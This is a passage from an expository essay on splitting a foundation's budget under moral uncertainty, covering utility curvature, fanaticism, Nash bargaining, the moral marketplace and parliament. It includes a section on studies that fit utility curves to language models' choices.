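The exponent on productivity, (1−γ)/γ, is zero only when γ = 1. For any other γ, a cause's share depends on how much a unit of money achieves there. Suppose wilderness becomes 10 times or a million times as productive as clinics and animals, while the credences stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Wilderness then gets the following number of units out of 100.

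| Curvature γ | Equally productive | 10 times as productive | A million times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 18.2 | over 99.99 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 0.02 |

When γ is below 1, the extra good that each unit does outweighs the declining value of further gains, so the trustees shift money towards more productive causes. Above 1, the declining value matters more, and they shift money away from those causes. At γ = 2 they give a very productive cause almost nothing, because a tiny sum brings it close to the ceiling.

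At γ = 0.9, a tenfold gap in productivity multiplies the ratio of wilderness's share to clinics' share by only 1.3, and a millionfold gap multiplies it by 4.6. At γ = 0.5, the same gaps multiply the ratio by ten and by a million. The trustees can therefore ignore modest differences in productivity if they are confident that curvature is close to 1, but they can ignore enormous differences only if it is extremely close.

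Below γ = 1, errors about productivity also matter. Armstrong warns that an agent considering many reward functions will spend most of its effort on those that are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. What is truly valuable may be hard to achieve, and would then get little of the agent's effort. He proposes rescaling the reward functions so that easy ones don't have an advantage, though he thinks every standard way of doing this introduces some distortion.

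### The cost of using the wrong curvature

Trustees who don't know γ need to know how much they lose by acting as if it were 1. One way to measure this is to convert each split into a guaranteed equivalent, meaning the number of useful units that would be just as good if the trustees could be sure of getting it under every hypothesis. For shares s_i, it is

100 × (Σ p_i (a_i s_i)^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

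At γ = 0.5 and equal productivity, the best split, 78/20/2, is worth 46.0 guaranteed units, and the proportional split, 60/30/10, is worth 43.7. Using the proportional split is therefore as bad as losing 5% of the budget and splitting the rest in the best way. The next table gives the same loss for each of the simple rules.

| Actual curvature γ | Loss from 100/0/0 | Loss from 60/30/10 | Loss from equal thirds |
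|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 23.3% | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 100% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 49.6% | 4.6% |

When productivity is equal, the proportional split never loses more than 10.5% for any curvature between 0.5 and 2, and neither of the other rules does as well over that range. At γ = 2, proportional and equal shares are equally good for any set of credences, because Σ p_i/s_i equals the number of hypotheses under both rules. Above γ = 2, the proportional split gets steadily worse, since it leaves wilderness with only 10 units when a shortage there would do great harm.

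The proportional split does much worse if productivity differs and curvature is low. Suppose utility is linear and wilderness is 100 times as productive as the other two causes. Each unit spent there is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 in expectation, so the best plan puts all 100 units there and has an expected utility of 1,000. The proportional split gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 × 100 = 145, a loss of about 85%. The loss is 38% at γ = 0.5 and only 9% at γ = 2, where it is smaller than with equal productivity.

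Under linear utility, this loss is limited. If the cause with the highest product of credence and productivity has credence p, the proportional split gives it a fraction p of the budget, and therefore achieves at least a fraction p of the best possible expected utility. For wilderness, that means at least 10%. If p is one in a million, the split is guaranteed only a millionth of the best possible expected utility.

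### When curvature differs between hypotheses

So far every hypothesis has had the same γ, but the utility functions for human health, animal welfare and wild landscapes need not be equally curved.

Suppose that the trustees have only two hypotheses. The first has credence 0.6 and logarithmic utility, so x units are worth ln x. The second has credence 0.4 and linear utility with a productivity of 0.1, so y units are worth 0.1y. An extra unit adds about 0.6/x to expected utility if it goes to the logarithmic hypothesis, and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 if it goes to the linear one. These are equal when x = 15, so the logarithmic hypothesis gets the first 15 units and the linear hypothesis gets the rest. The logarithmic hypothesis gets 15 units from a budget of 100 and the same 15 from a budget of a million, which is only 0.0015%, even though the trustees think it is more likely.

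The figure of 15 depends on the scale. A productivity of 0.1 implies that one more unit for the linear cause is worth about as much as a 10% increase in resources for the logarithmic one. If the trustees judged that a unit was worth a 1% increase instead, the productivity would be 0.01 and the logarithmic hypothesis would get up to 150 units. Counting money in tens of units without changing the 0.1 in the formula has the same effect, because the answer is then 15 tens. Changing units makes no difference when both hypotheses are logarithmic, but if one is linear, the trustees need an intertheoretic comparison between a unit under that hypothesis and a percentage increase under the other to find a split.

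A smaller difference in curvature has a similar but slower effect. For example, suppose the second hypothesis has a curvature of 0.5 and a productivity of 1, and everything else stays the same.

| Budget | Units for the logarithmic hypothesis (credence 0.6) | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 100 | 13.9 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 149 | 1.5% |

As the budget grows, the share going to the hypothesis with the lowest curvature approaches 100%, whatever its credence. A small foundation and a very rich one with identical beliefs should therefore divide their money differently. If every hypothesis has the same curvature, the shares are the same at every budget.

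The same thing happens if the trustees are unsure about curvature itself. Say they have 99% credence in hypotheses with logarithmic utility and 1% in one with linear utility and a productivity of 1. The logarithmic hypotheses together get at most 0.99/0.01 = 99 units. With a budget of 100, the linear hypothesis gets 1 unit, in line with its credence, but with a budget of 10,000 it gets 99% of the money. For large budgets, averaging over possible curvatures therefore gives nearly the same split as assuming that the lowest curvature is correct.

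### Tiny credences and huge stakes

Agents can think of many unlikely hypotheses about value. Suppose the trustees have credence 0.99 in one hypothesis and one in a million in each of 10,000 others, which have a total credence of 1%. If all are equally productive, the 10,000 together get 1% of the budget at γ = 1. At γ = 2, each hypothesis's share is proportional to the square root of its credence. That is 0.001 for each unlikely hypothesis, or 10 in total, against 0.995 for the main one, so the unlikely hypotheses get about 91% of the budget. At γ = 0.5, they get about one part in a hundred million.

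High curvature therefore gives long lists of hypotheses a large influence on the split, because leaving any hypothesis with very little seems disastrous. The trustees could cut the list, but any rule for doing so would need a threshold below which a hypothesis is too unlikely to count. A proportional split limits the influence of a long list to its total credence, for the same reason that it isn't affected by dividing a hypothesis in two.

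Low curvature has the opposite problem. If utility is linear, an unlikely hypothesis can receive the whole budget when its stakes are high enough. For example, a unit spent on a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million and a productivity of ten million is worth 10 in expectation, while a unit spent on a near-certain hypothesis with a productivity of 1 is worth less than 1. Philosophers call a theory of choice *fanatical* if tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs can determine its recommendations in this way.

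Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, shows how easily this happens to an agent who averages over moral theories. The agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which one option scores 10 and another 5, and credence 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, on which the first scores 5 and the second a million. The expected scores are about 10 and 15, so the agent should choose the second option, though it is almost certain that the first is better.

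As utility becomes more curved, from γ = 0 to γ = 1, claims of high productivity affect the split less. By the formula, a one-in-a-million hypothesis would need a productivity of a million at γ = 0 to get as much as a hypothesis with a credence near 1. It would need a trillion at γ = 0.5 and 10^60 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, no productivity is high enough.

But stakes can also take the form of weight. Baker discusses *amplified* theories, which make the same recommendations as an ordinary moral theory for the same reasons, but multiply its stakes by some factor. Baker argues that very little evidence could therefore count against them, and that nobody can claim to know they are all false. In the trustees' problem the amplifying factor is a weight, and a logarithm doesn't cancel weights. An amplified hypothesis with a credence of one in a million and a weight of a million has about the same product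 of credence and weight as a near-certain one with a weight of 1, so it gets about half the budget.

The trustees can rule this out by giving every hypothesis the same weight. Baker considers a related remedy, which uses statistics to make every theory's scores comparable, but rejects it because the agent then stops responding to how much is at stake. Equal weights with logarithmic utility have the same drawback, because productivity then has no effect on the split.

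Another remedy is to apply a curve to the scores, representing caution about moral risk. Baker's example is the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which levels off so that no score can count for more than 100. The two options are then worth about 9.97 and 5, so the first option, which the moderate theory favors, is chosen. Taking a plain logarithm of the scores would also favor the first option, unless the stakes under the fanatical theory were about 10^30,000.

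The first of Baker's two objections to this remedy is that a ceiling hides differences that should matter. Suppose an agent has credence 0.49 in a theory on which 100,000 is at stake, and credence 0.51 in a theory on which 10,000 is at stake in the opposite direction. The ceiling lowers both scores to 100, so the agent follows the second theory, although the first has nearly the same credence and ten times the stakes.

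Baker's second objection is that an agent who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether this kind of caution is appropriate. If it has some credence that it should simply maximize the expected score, the stakes look far higher on that view than on the cautious one, and the same problem arises when the agent averages over theories of caution. This resembles the case in which linear utility received nearly all of a large budget on 1% credence. The agent can refuse to average over these theories, but then it needs a reason to treat this uncertainty differently from its other uncertainty.

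The trustees also can't just declare that utility is logarithmic under every hypothesis. On total welfarism, the view that a world is better the more well-being it contains, an extra happy life adds the same value however many there already are. Baker quotes Bradley Monton's remark that the well-being of additional orphans matters "just as much as that of the already-considered sweet little orphans". A trustee who assigns this view diminishing marginal utility in lives has replaced it with a different view.

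However, the curvature in the formula applies to money, which may have diminishing returns even if lives do not. If each further life costs more to save than the one before, total welfarism implies a curved utility function for the budget. Its curvature then depends on the costs of saving lives, which trustees can study.

### Why returns to solving problems may be logarithmic

Some of the best arguments for logarithmic returns concern research. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many separate problems, which he describes as a first-order approximation like Moore's law. Problems in a field often vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Suppose there are about as many problems at each order of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Then solving all the problems that cost around 10 units brings as much benefit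 as solving all those that cost around 1, but costs ten times as much. Each doubling of total spending therefore adds about the same benefit.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence is that many fields have made steady progress while their resources grew exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. In 1978, Nicholas Rescher found this pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing spending, though Cotton-Barratt notes that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain this.

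He applies the same reasoning to income. Opportunities to improve a life range in cost from clean water to a mansion, and people take the cheap and valuable ones first. He reports that the relationship between consumption and quality of life looks roughly logarithmic in the data, but he doesn't estimate the curvature. He expects the pattern to fail among the very poor and the very rich.

The law also fails in some fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic relation between first-rate contributors and all contributors in mature fields, but a square-root relation in new ones. The square root corresponds to γ = 0.5, at which the trustees would give clinics 78 units. Cotton-Barratt also simulated a field whose researchers know nothing about which problems are easy, and so work on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling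 spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the value of the next unit by 1.4, a curvature of about 0.5, whereas a logarithm would halve it. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9 and the curvature about 0.9. He suspects that the departure from logarithmic returns is largely an artefact of the model, since researchers in real fields usually discover new questions as they solve old ones.

A single problem of unknown difficulty can have a curvature above 1. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from complete ignorance about the scale of the problem and then updates on the effort already spent without solving it. The resulting probability that a total effort x will be enough is 1 − (x_0/x)^α, where x_0 is the effort so far. The post suggests estimating α from problems that people have already solved, because it is hard to determine by reasoning alone. The slope of the probability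 curve falls as x^−(1+α), so the curvature is 1 + α, which is close to the logarithmic value of 1 only if α is small.

These curves describe total spending on a problem, so a small donor still has to allow for other people's money. Each curve also has a weight, which is the value of doubling the resources. In one of Cotton-Barratt's illustrations, medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade, or about 14 months per doubling. A doubling in another field might achieve much more or much less, so even if returns are logarithmic everywhere, the trustees would have to estimate its value separately for clinics, animals and wilderness.

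### Fitted curves for language models

Researchers have also started to measure the curvature of language models' preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility to each outcome that best explained the choices. For outcomes that involved N units of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country, they then fitted the curve

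U(N) = a ln N + b

This is a logarithmic utility function with weight a, and b affects only productivity. The curve very closely fits the utilities of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, over various amounts of well-being for different individuals.

The logarithmic fits reported by Mazeika and colleagues are weaker evidence for logarithmic utility than they appear. The study left out goods for which the logarithm fitted badly, and a power function with a curvature of 0.8 can look much like a logarithm over a limited range of quantities. Because the method infers utilities from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, a model that finds 10 and 20 lives as easy to tell apart as 100 and 200 could produce a logarithmic curve without valuing lives that way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the fitting procedure with newer choices of outcomes, reports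 a gap between models' fitted utilities and their behaviour.

Choices between gambles test curvature more directly. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times some amount of money, and found the guaranteed sum that each model treated as equally good. A model with logarithmic utility would accept 13.4% less than the average payoff to avoid the risk, and one with γ = 2 would accept 25% less.

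| Model | Discount at $10 | Implied γ | Discount at $10 million | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | about 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | 0.4 | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | 0.75 | about 24% | 1.9 |

No single γ describes any of these models. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every amount. The implied values also assume that curvature explains the whole discount. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that an agent may prefer the sure sum because it dislikes risk or because extra money is worth less to it, and they didn't try to separate the two.

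When the payoffs were abstract tokens, newer models came closer to maximizing the expected number of tokens. For a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens, OpenAI's full-size models went from clearly preferring safety in GPT-4.1 to being risk-neutral in GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the average payoff. A model that treated the foundation's budget units this way would give all 100 to clinics.

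The measured curvature also depends on how researchers ask. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12. When a model rated each sum in a separate prompt, its ratings rose in proportion to the sum raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, which corresponds to a curvature of about 0.6 to 1. When two of the models rated all the sums together, the powers were between 0.87 and 0.98, so the curvature almost disappeared. Most of the models' choices between gambles and sure sums tracked expected value. A standard estimate for people, also from choices between gambles, is a power of about 0.88, but it describes gains and losses relative to what people already have, so it is little guide to their utility from total resources.

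Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse when choosing investments, though the degree varied by developer. Reordering the options, or adding one clearly worse than an existing option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model until its choices matched a level of risk aversion chosen in advance. A developer who wants an agent to split a budget as if γ were 1 can probably train it to do so, but measurements of existing models don't show whether 1 is the right value.

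## Proportional splits from bargaining between hypotheses

Trustees who can't tell how fast returns diminish can also reach the 60/30/10 split by treating the three hypotheses as parties that must agree on a budget, instead of averaging over them as a bettor would over the horses in a race.

### Two places to put the logarithm

So far the logarithm has described how much resources are worth under each hypothesis. It can instead describe how the agent combines the hypotheses. Suppose utility is linear under all three, so that x_i units are worth u_i = x_i, and the trustees choose the split that maximizes

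Σ p_i ln u_i

This is the same sum as before, so the answer is again x_i = p_i B. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers themselves, so the trustees are maximizing the product

Π u_i^(p_i)

where Π means multiplying over the hypotheses. The 60/30/10 split scores 40.7, equal thirds scores 33.3, and giving everything to clinics scores 0.

The two versions give different advice when the trustees are also unsure about facts. Suppose they can swap their budget of 100 units for a gamble with equal chances of 190 and 30 units. If utility is logarithmic under each hypothesis, they should refuse, because the gamble is only as good as having √(190 × 30) ≈ 75 units for sure. If utility is linear and they take the logarithm of expected utility under each hypothesis, they should accept, because the gamble raises the expected units for every cause by 10%.

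Putting the logarithm in the combining step also makes weights irrelevant. Multiplying B's utilities by ten multiplies the product by 10^0.3, or about 2, for every split, so the best split stays the same. With logarithmic utilities and ordinary averaging, giving B ten times the weight moved the split to 16/81/3.

The best split also stays the same if utility has the same curvature under every hypothesis and that curvature is below 1. For example, if utility is the square root of resources under every hypothesis, the product is replaced by its square root, so 60/30/10 is still best, whereas maximizing expected utility would give 78/20/2. If the curvature is above 1, a hypothesis with no resources has a utility of minus infinity, so the product needs a different starting point.

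### Nash's solution

This product is a form of the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for people who can all gain by cooperating but disagree about how. Each party has a utility function, and there is a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable outcome:

- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, makes no difference to the outcome.
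- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the others.
- Symmetry: parties with the same utility function and the same disagreement utility end up equally well off.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to what they choose.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximize the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. This rule favours even gains. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a deal that gives two parties 4 each beats one that gives them 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12.

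Nash's symmetry condition doesn't suit parties with unequal credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, therefore raise each gain to the power of the credence:

Π (u_i − d_i)^(p_i)

Here d_i is hypothesis i's utility at the disagreement point. Splitting a hypothesis with credence p into two identical ones with credences q and p−q leaves this product unchanged, because x^q × x^(p−q) = x^p.

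Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version of the product in which gains are not raised to the power of credences, and say the difference is unimportant for their purposes. But it can matter if someone divides a hypothesis in two. Suppose two parties would split a gain of 10 equally. If the trustees list the first party as two identical hypotheses, its gain counts twice in the product, and its share rises from 5 to about 6.7.

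Real negotiators usually know what will happen if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that nothing settles this for imaginary parties, so a theorist has to choose the outcome that follows failure, called the disagreement point. They consider doing nothing, giving each party its worst available outcome, and holding a lottery in which each party's chance of deciding everything equals its credence. If the trustees' utilities are linear, all three choices lead to a 60/30/10 split.

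Other choices don't. With linear utilities, the parties first receive what the disagreement point gives them and then divide the rest of the budget in proportion to credence:

x_i = d_i + p_i (B − Σ d_j)

If wilderness would get 10 units without an agreement and the others nothing, the split is 54/27/19.

The choice of disagreement point also matters when utilities curve differently. Harry Lloyd, in a 2022 paper for the Happier Lives Institute, considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Utility is the square root of the share spent on health under the first theory, and linear in the share spent on future generations under the second. Health gets about half the money if the disagreement point is the lottery, and 43% if it is the worst outcome for each theory. Health gets less than 60% because, under a theory with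 curved utility, a small certain share is better than risking getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

### Doing without a common scale

Scale invariance lets the trustees bargain without an intertheoretic comparison. They only need to know how good each split is according to each hypothesis.

Whether this is an advantage depends on whether such comparisons make sense. Lloyd describes a case that seems to count against bargaining. If an agent moves its credence from a theory to an amplified version of it, with stakes a hundred times higher, then under bargaining the agent should act exactly as before. Lloyd replies that it is meaningless to say everything matters a hundred times more, because units of moral importance exist only within a theory.

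MacAskill and his co-authors disagree. They imagine two versions of utilitarianism that treat human welfare the same way, but only one also counts animal welfare. They argue that saving a human life surely matters equally under both. Lloyd replies that one could just as well say it matters more under the version that counts only humans, where nothing competes with human welfare.

He also gives an example in which every exchange rate seems wrong. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by their total happiness and average utilitarianism by happiness per person. If one unit of total happiness counts as much as one unit of average happiness, then raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view. If average happiness counts for much more, the average view dominates in other cases, such as adding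 a billion people at the cost of a 0.1% fall in the average. So no rate makes the stakes look balanced in every case, but a rate could still be correct, since the stakes may really be unbalanced.

### The geometric expectation

Scott Garrabrant, who devised the example of Nora, Sam and Lee betting on a coin, thinks that logarithms make a simple idea look complicated. An ordinary expectation multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The *geometric expectation* raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. In *The Geometric Expectation*, he points out that Kelly bettors maximize the geometric expectation of wealth, and that Nash bargaining maximizes the geometric expectation of utility for someone who doesn't know which party they are. The geometric expectation is also easier to interpret than an expected logarithm, because the trustees'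 40.7 is a number of units, while it is hard to say what a "log unit" would be.

Garrabrant also argues that Nash bargaining reconciles two ideas of fairness, maximizing the average of everyone's utility and maximizing the utility of whoever is worst off. Both require a common scale, and there is always a scale on which the Nash solution satisfies both. For the trustees, this means dividing the units for clinics by 60, for animals by 30 and for wilderness by 10. The credence-weighted average is then 1 for every split of 100 units, so 60/30/10 is as good as any other by the first standard, and it is the only split that leaves no hypothesis below 1. However, the trustees can find these scales only by first working out the Nash solution, so the agreement isn't independent evidence for it.

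He also suggests that people evolved to think in terms of geometric expectations and that his own online community has pushed them too far towards ordinary ones. He doesn't test this hypothesis.

Several commenters on his post point out that the geometric expectation depends on where zero is set. It makes no sense if some utilities are negative, and adding a constant to every utility can change which option is best. One commenter considers a coin flip that pays either 1 cent or 100 dollars. Its geometric expectation is 1 dollar, an absurdly low price. But for someone who already has 1,000 dollars, the flip is worth √(1,000.01 × 1,100) − 1,000 ≈ 48.81 dollars. Wealth has an obvious zero, but under a hypothesis mainly about preventing suffering, most outcomes may be bad, and the agent has to decide which one counts as zero. In Nash's theory the disagreement point serves as zero, but the agent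 still has to choose it.

### Preferring a coin flip to both of its outcomes

Suppose the foundation owns a building that could become a clinic or an animal shelter, and the trustees have credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. The clinic is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and the shelter is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, so the product is 0 whichever use they choose. If they toss a coin, the expected utility is 0.5 under both hypotheses and the product is 0.5. The trustees should therefore strictly prefer tossing the coin to choosing either use outright.

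No one who maximizes expected utility can have this preference, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its prizes. The preference violates the *independence axiom*, which states that if someone prefers A to B, they should also prefer a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the other three axioms behind expected utility are relatively uncontroversial, and the theory depends very heavily on independence.

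Garrabrant accepts that his agents break the axiom and argues that the axiom is wrong. He imagines a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob has an 80% chance of being offered a wonderful job in California. The following utilities fit his story if California is worth 2 to Alice and 20 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
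| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 16.8 | 33.6 |

If California isn't an option, they should choose Boston. If it might be, they should plan on Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already benefits so much from the chance of California.

The usual objection is that someone could exploit them. If the job falls through, they are left to choose between Atlanta and Boston, and someone could charge them a cent to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they agreed to Atlanta as part of a plan that was fair overall. They stick to it even though they now know that the part that favoured Bob won't happen.

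Critics answer that this describes a procedure for settling disputes, not a preference. John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that if a group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility and respect whatever its members unanimously prefer, the group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Critics also point out that if Bob could compensate Alice at a known rate, they should choose Boston and have him pay her. Garrabrant assumes that the decision is too big for such compensation to be possible.

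The fairness argument is weaker for an agent that is unsure what is valuable. Alice and Bob both exist, so either can be treated badly, but if the trustees toss a coin to be fair to animals and it turns out that only human health matters, their fairness helped no one. The dispute makes little difference if they can divide the budget finely. With linear utilities, splitting it 60/30/10 is exactly as good as a lottery with those chances, and if returns diminish at all, the split is better.

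### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their Moral Marketplace Theory on markets, in which people own things before they start to bargain. Each moral theory has an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals with one another. If they can't agree, each spends their share on whatever their theory ranks highest, so the disagreement point is the proportional split.

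Their case "Torn Up" shows how this differs from maximizing expected utility. Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good if she spends it on deworming pills for distant children as on local soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in a theory on which the soup kitchens do five times as much good as the pills. If she spends d% on deworming, the two theories value her donations at

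5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d

Her expected value is then

0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

The expected value is highest, at 340, when all the money goes to deworming. A 60/40 split gives 308, about 9% less. But this result depends on how values are compared between the two theories. Doubling the second theory's numbers may be equally reasonable, and the expected value would then be 460 − 0.8d, so all the money should go to soup kitchens. In the marketplace, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so Jane splits her money 60/40 on either scale.

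Deals matter when one theory's spending undoes another's. In "Procreation", Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which she should fund fertility treatment because it creates happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and she should fund contraception. If each representative spends half the money, their efforts cancel out. Both theories also see some value in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions that Jane spends on fertility, contraception and nets, their values are

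10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, both values are 0. The two values always add up to 6m, which is at most 6, so their product is at most 3 × 3 = 9. It reaches 9 only when all the money goes to nets, so that is the Nash solution.

With unequal credences, the deal covers less of the budget. If Jane has 90% credence in total utilitarianism, its representative won't give up the whole fertility budget for nets. By the same formulas, the Nash solution is to spend 78% on fertility, 22% on nets and nothing on contraception. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, Michael Plant suggests that if one representative has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer one might prefer not to bargain and to accept that the other will undo a little of their work. But both would still gain from a smaller deal in which each moves £1 to a cause they both value.

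Kaczmarek and colleagues think that the marketplace also avoids making morality too demanding. George could save a child's life with the money he has set aside for his dream car. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits him to buy the car, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must donate. Because donating is certainly permissible and buying the car might be gravely wrong, maximizing expected value seems to require him to donate, however little credence he has in Singer's view. In the marketplace, Singer's representative can't take the common-sense representative's share, so George may donate only the fraction of the money that matches his credence in Singer's view. Similarly, a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes gets only a tiny share, which prevents fanaticism.

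Kaczmarek and colleagues assume the proportional split, saying that their theory "builds in" proportionality as the default. The bargaining determines only which departures from that split are improvements, so it gives no further reason to think that a theory with 30% credence is entitled to 30% of the budget.

Lloyd, who developed an earlier version of the same idea, justifies the starting point by comparing an uncertain agent to a society whose members want different things. Societies have to divide scarce resources among their members, and one solution is to give everyone a fair share and let them trade. The analogy's main weakness is one it shares with the coin-toss argument, because a false moral theory isn't worse off when it gets less than a fair share, as a citizen would be.

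### Choices that can't be divided

Splitting resources can be the worst option. In "Mining Safari", 10 giraffes are trapped in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B, and there isn't time to block both shafts against a flood. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals. The agent has equal credence in Singer's utilitarianism, under which giraffes and canaries count equally, and in Shelly Kagan's view, under which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

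| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Each representative now has a lottery ticket whose chance of deciding the matter equals the agent's credence in their theory. Without a deal, Singer's representative would block Shaft B and Kagan's would block Shaft A. The lottery is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both representatives agree to it before the draw.

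The table gives 16 and 8 for blocking neither shaft, but the number of animals saved would give 18 and 9. The correction makes the deal more attractive, and it also changes the comparison with expected value. With the table's figures, blocking Shaft B has the highest expected value, 12.5 against 12 for blocking neither. If Kagan's view instead counts a canary as 1 and a giraffe as 4, blocking Shaft A is best, 25 against 24. With the corrected figures, blocking neither is best on both scales, so the case separates bargaining from expected value less sharply than the table's figures would imply.

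Sometimes no deal is possible. In the trolley case, the representative of a view with 10% credence wants the agent to push the man onto the track, and the representative of a view with 90% credence wants the opposite. The lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". An alternative is to let the representatives bargain as if the lottery will take place, and then choose whichever option would have been most likely to win. In cases of pure conflict, the agent then does what it thinks is most probably right, rather than acting in proportion to its credences.

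When a budget comes in several indivisible parts, Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each, and with many small parts the result approaches the proportional split. For example, if the trustees have ten grants of 10 units each, wilderness gets one grant on average but has a 35% chance of getting none. If returns diminish, all three representatives would rather agree on a split of six, three and one.

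### The moral parliament

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had earlier suggested a parliament of moral theories. In the version described in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, who negotiate before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a small party is worth bargaining with.

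In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs also matters but that of clams is negligible, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Her favourite theory favours the pie, and the linguine is the option she thinks most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which no one strongly opposes. They base this on their judgement of what the delegates would probably do, because the example doesn't contain enough detail to calculate an answer.

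The parliament reaches a proportional budget only through negotiation. If delegates simply voted for their favourite split, the 60 who represent human health could give clinics the whole budget. A parliament's majority preferences can also be cyclic. With three theories of equal credence, two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A.

### How many decisions to bargain over at once

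Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise an objection to both the parliament and the marketplace, which they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation decision matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing decision does. The following numbers illustrate the case.

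| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, help the homeless | 1 | 1 |
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 11 | 0 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | 0 | 11 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 10 | 10 |

If the representatives bargain over both choices together, each gives way on the choice they care less about, and they agree on the last plan. If they bargain over the choices separately, neither has anything to trade, and they settle each choice by an even lottery. The lotteries have an expected value of 5.5 on both theories and a one in four chance of producing the first plan, which both theories rank far below the last one. So the verdict depends on how Jenny groups her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that any grouping is arbitrary unless it covers her whole life, and that bargaining over her whole life would be impractical.

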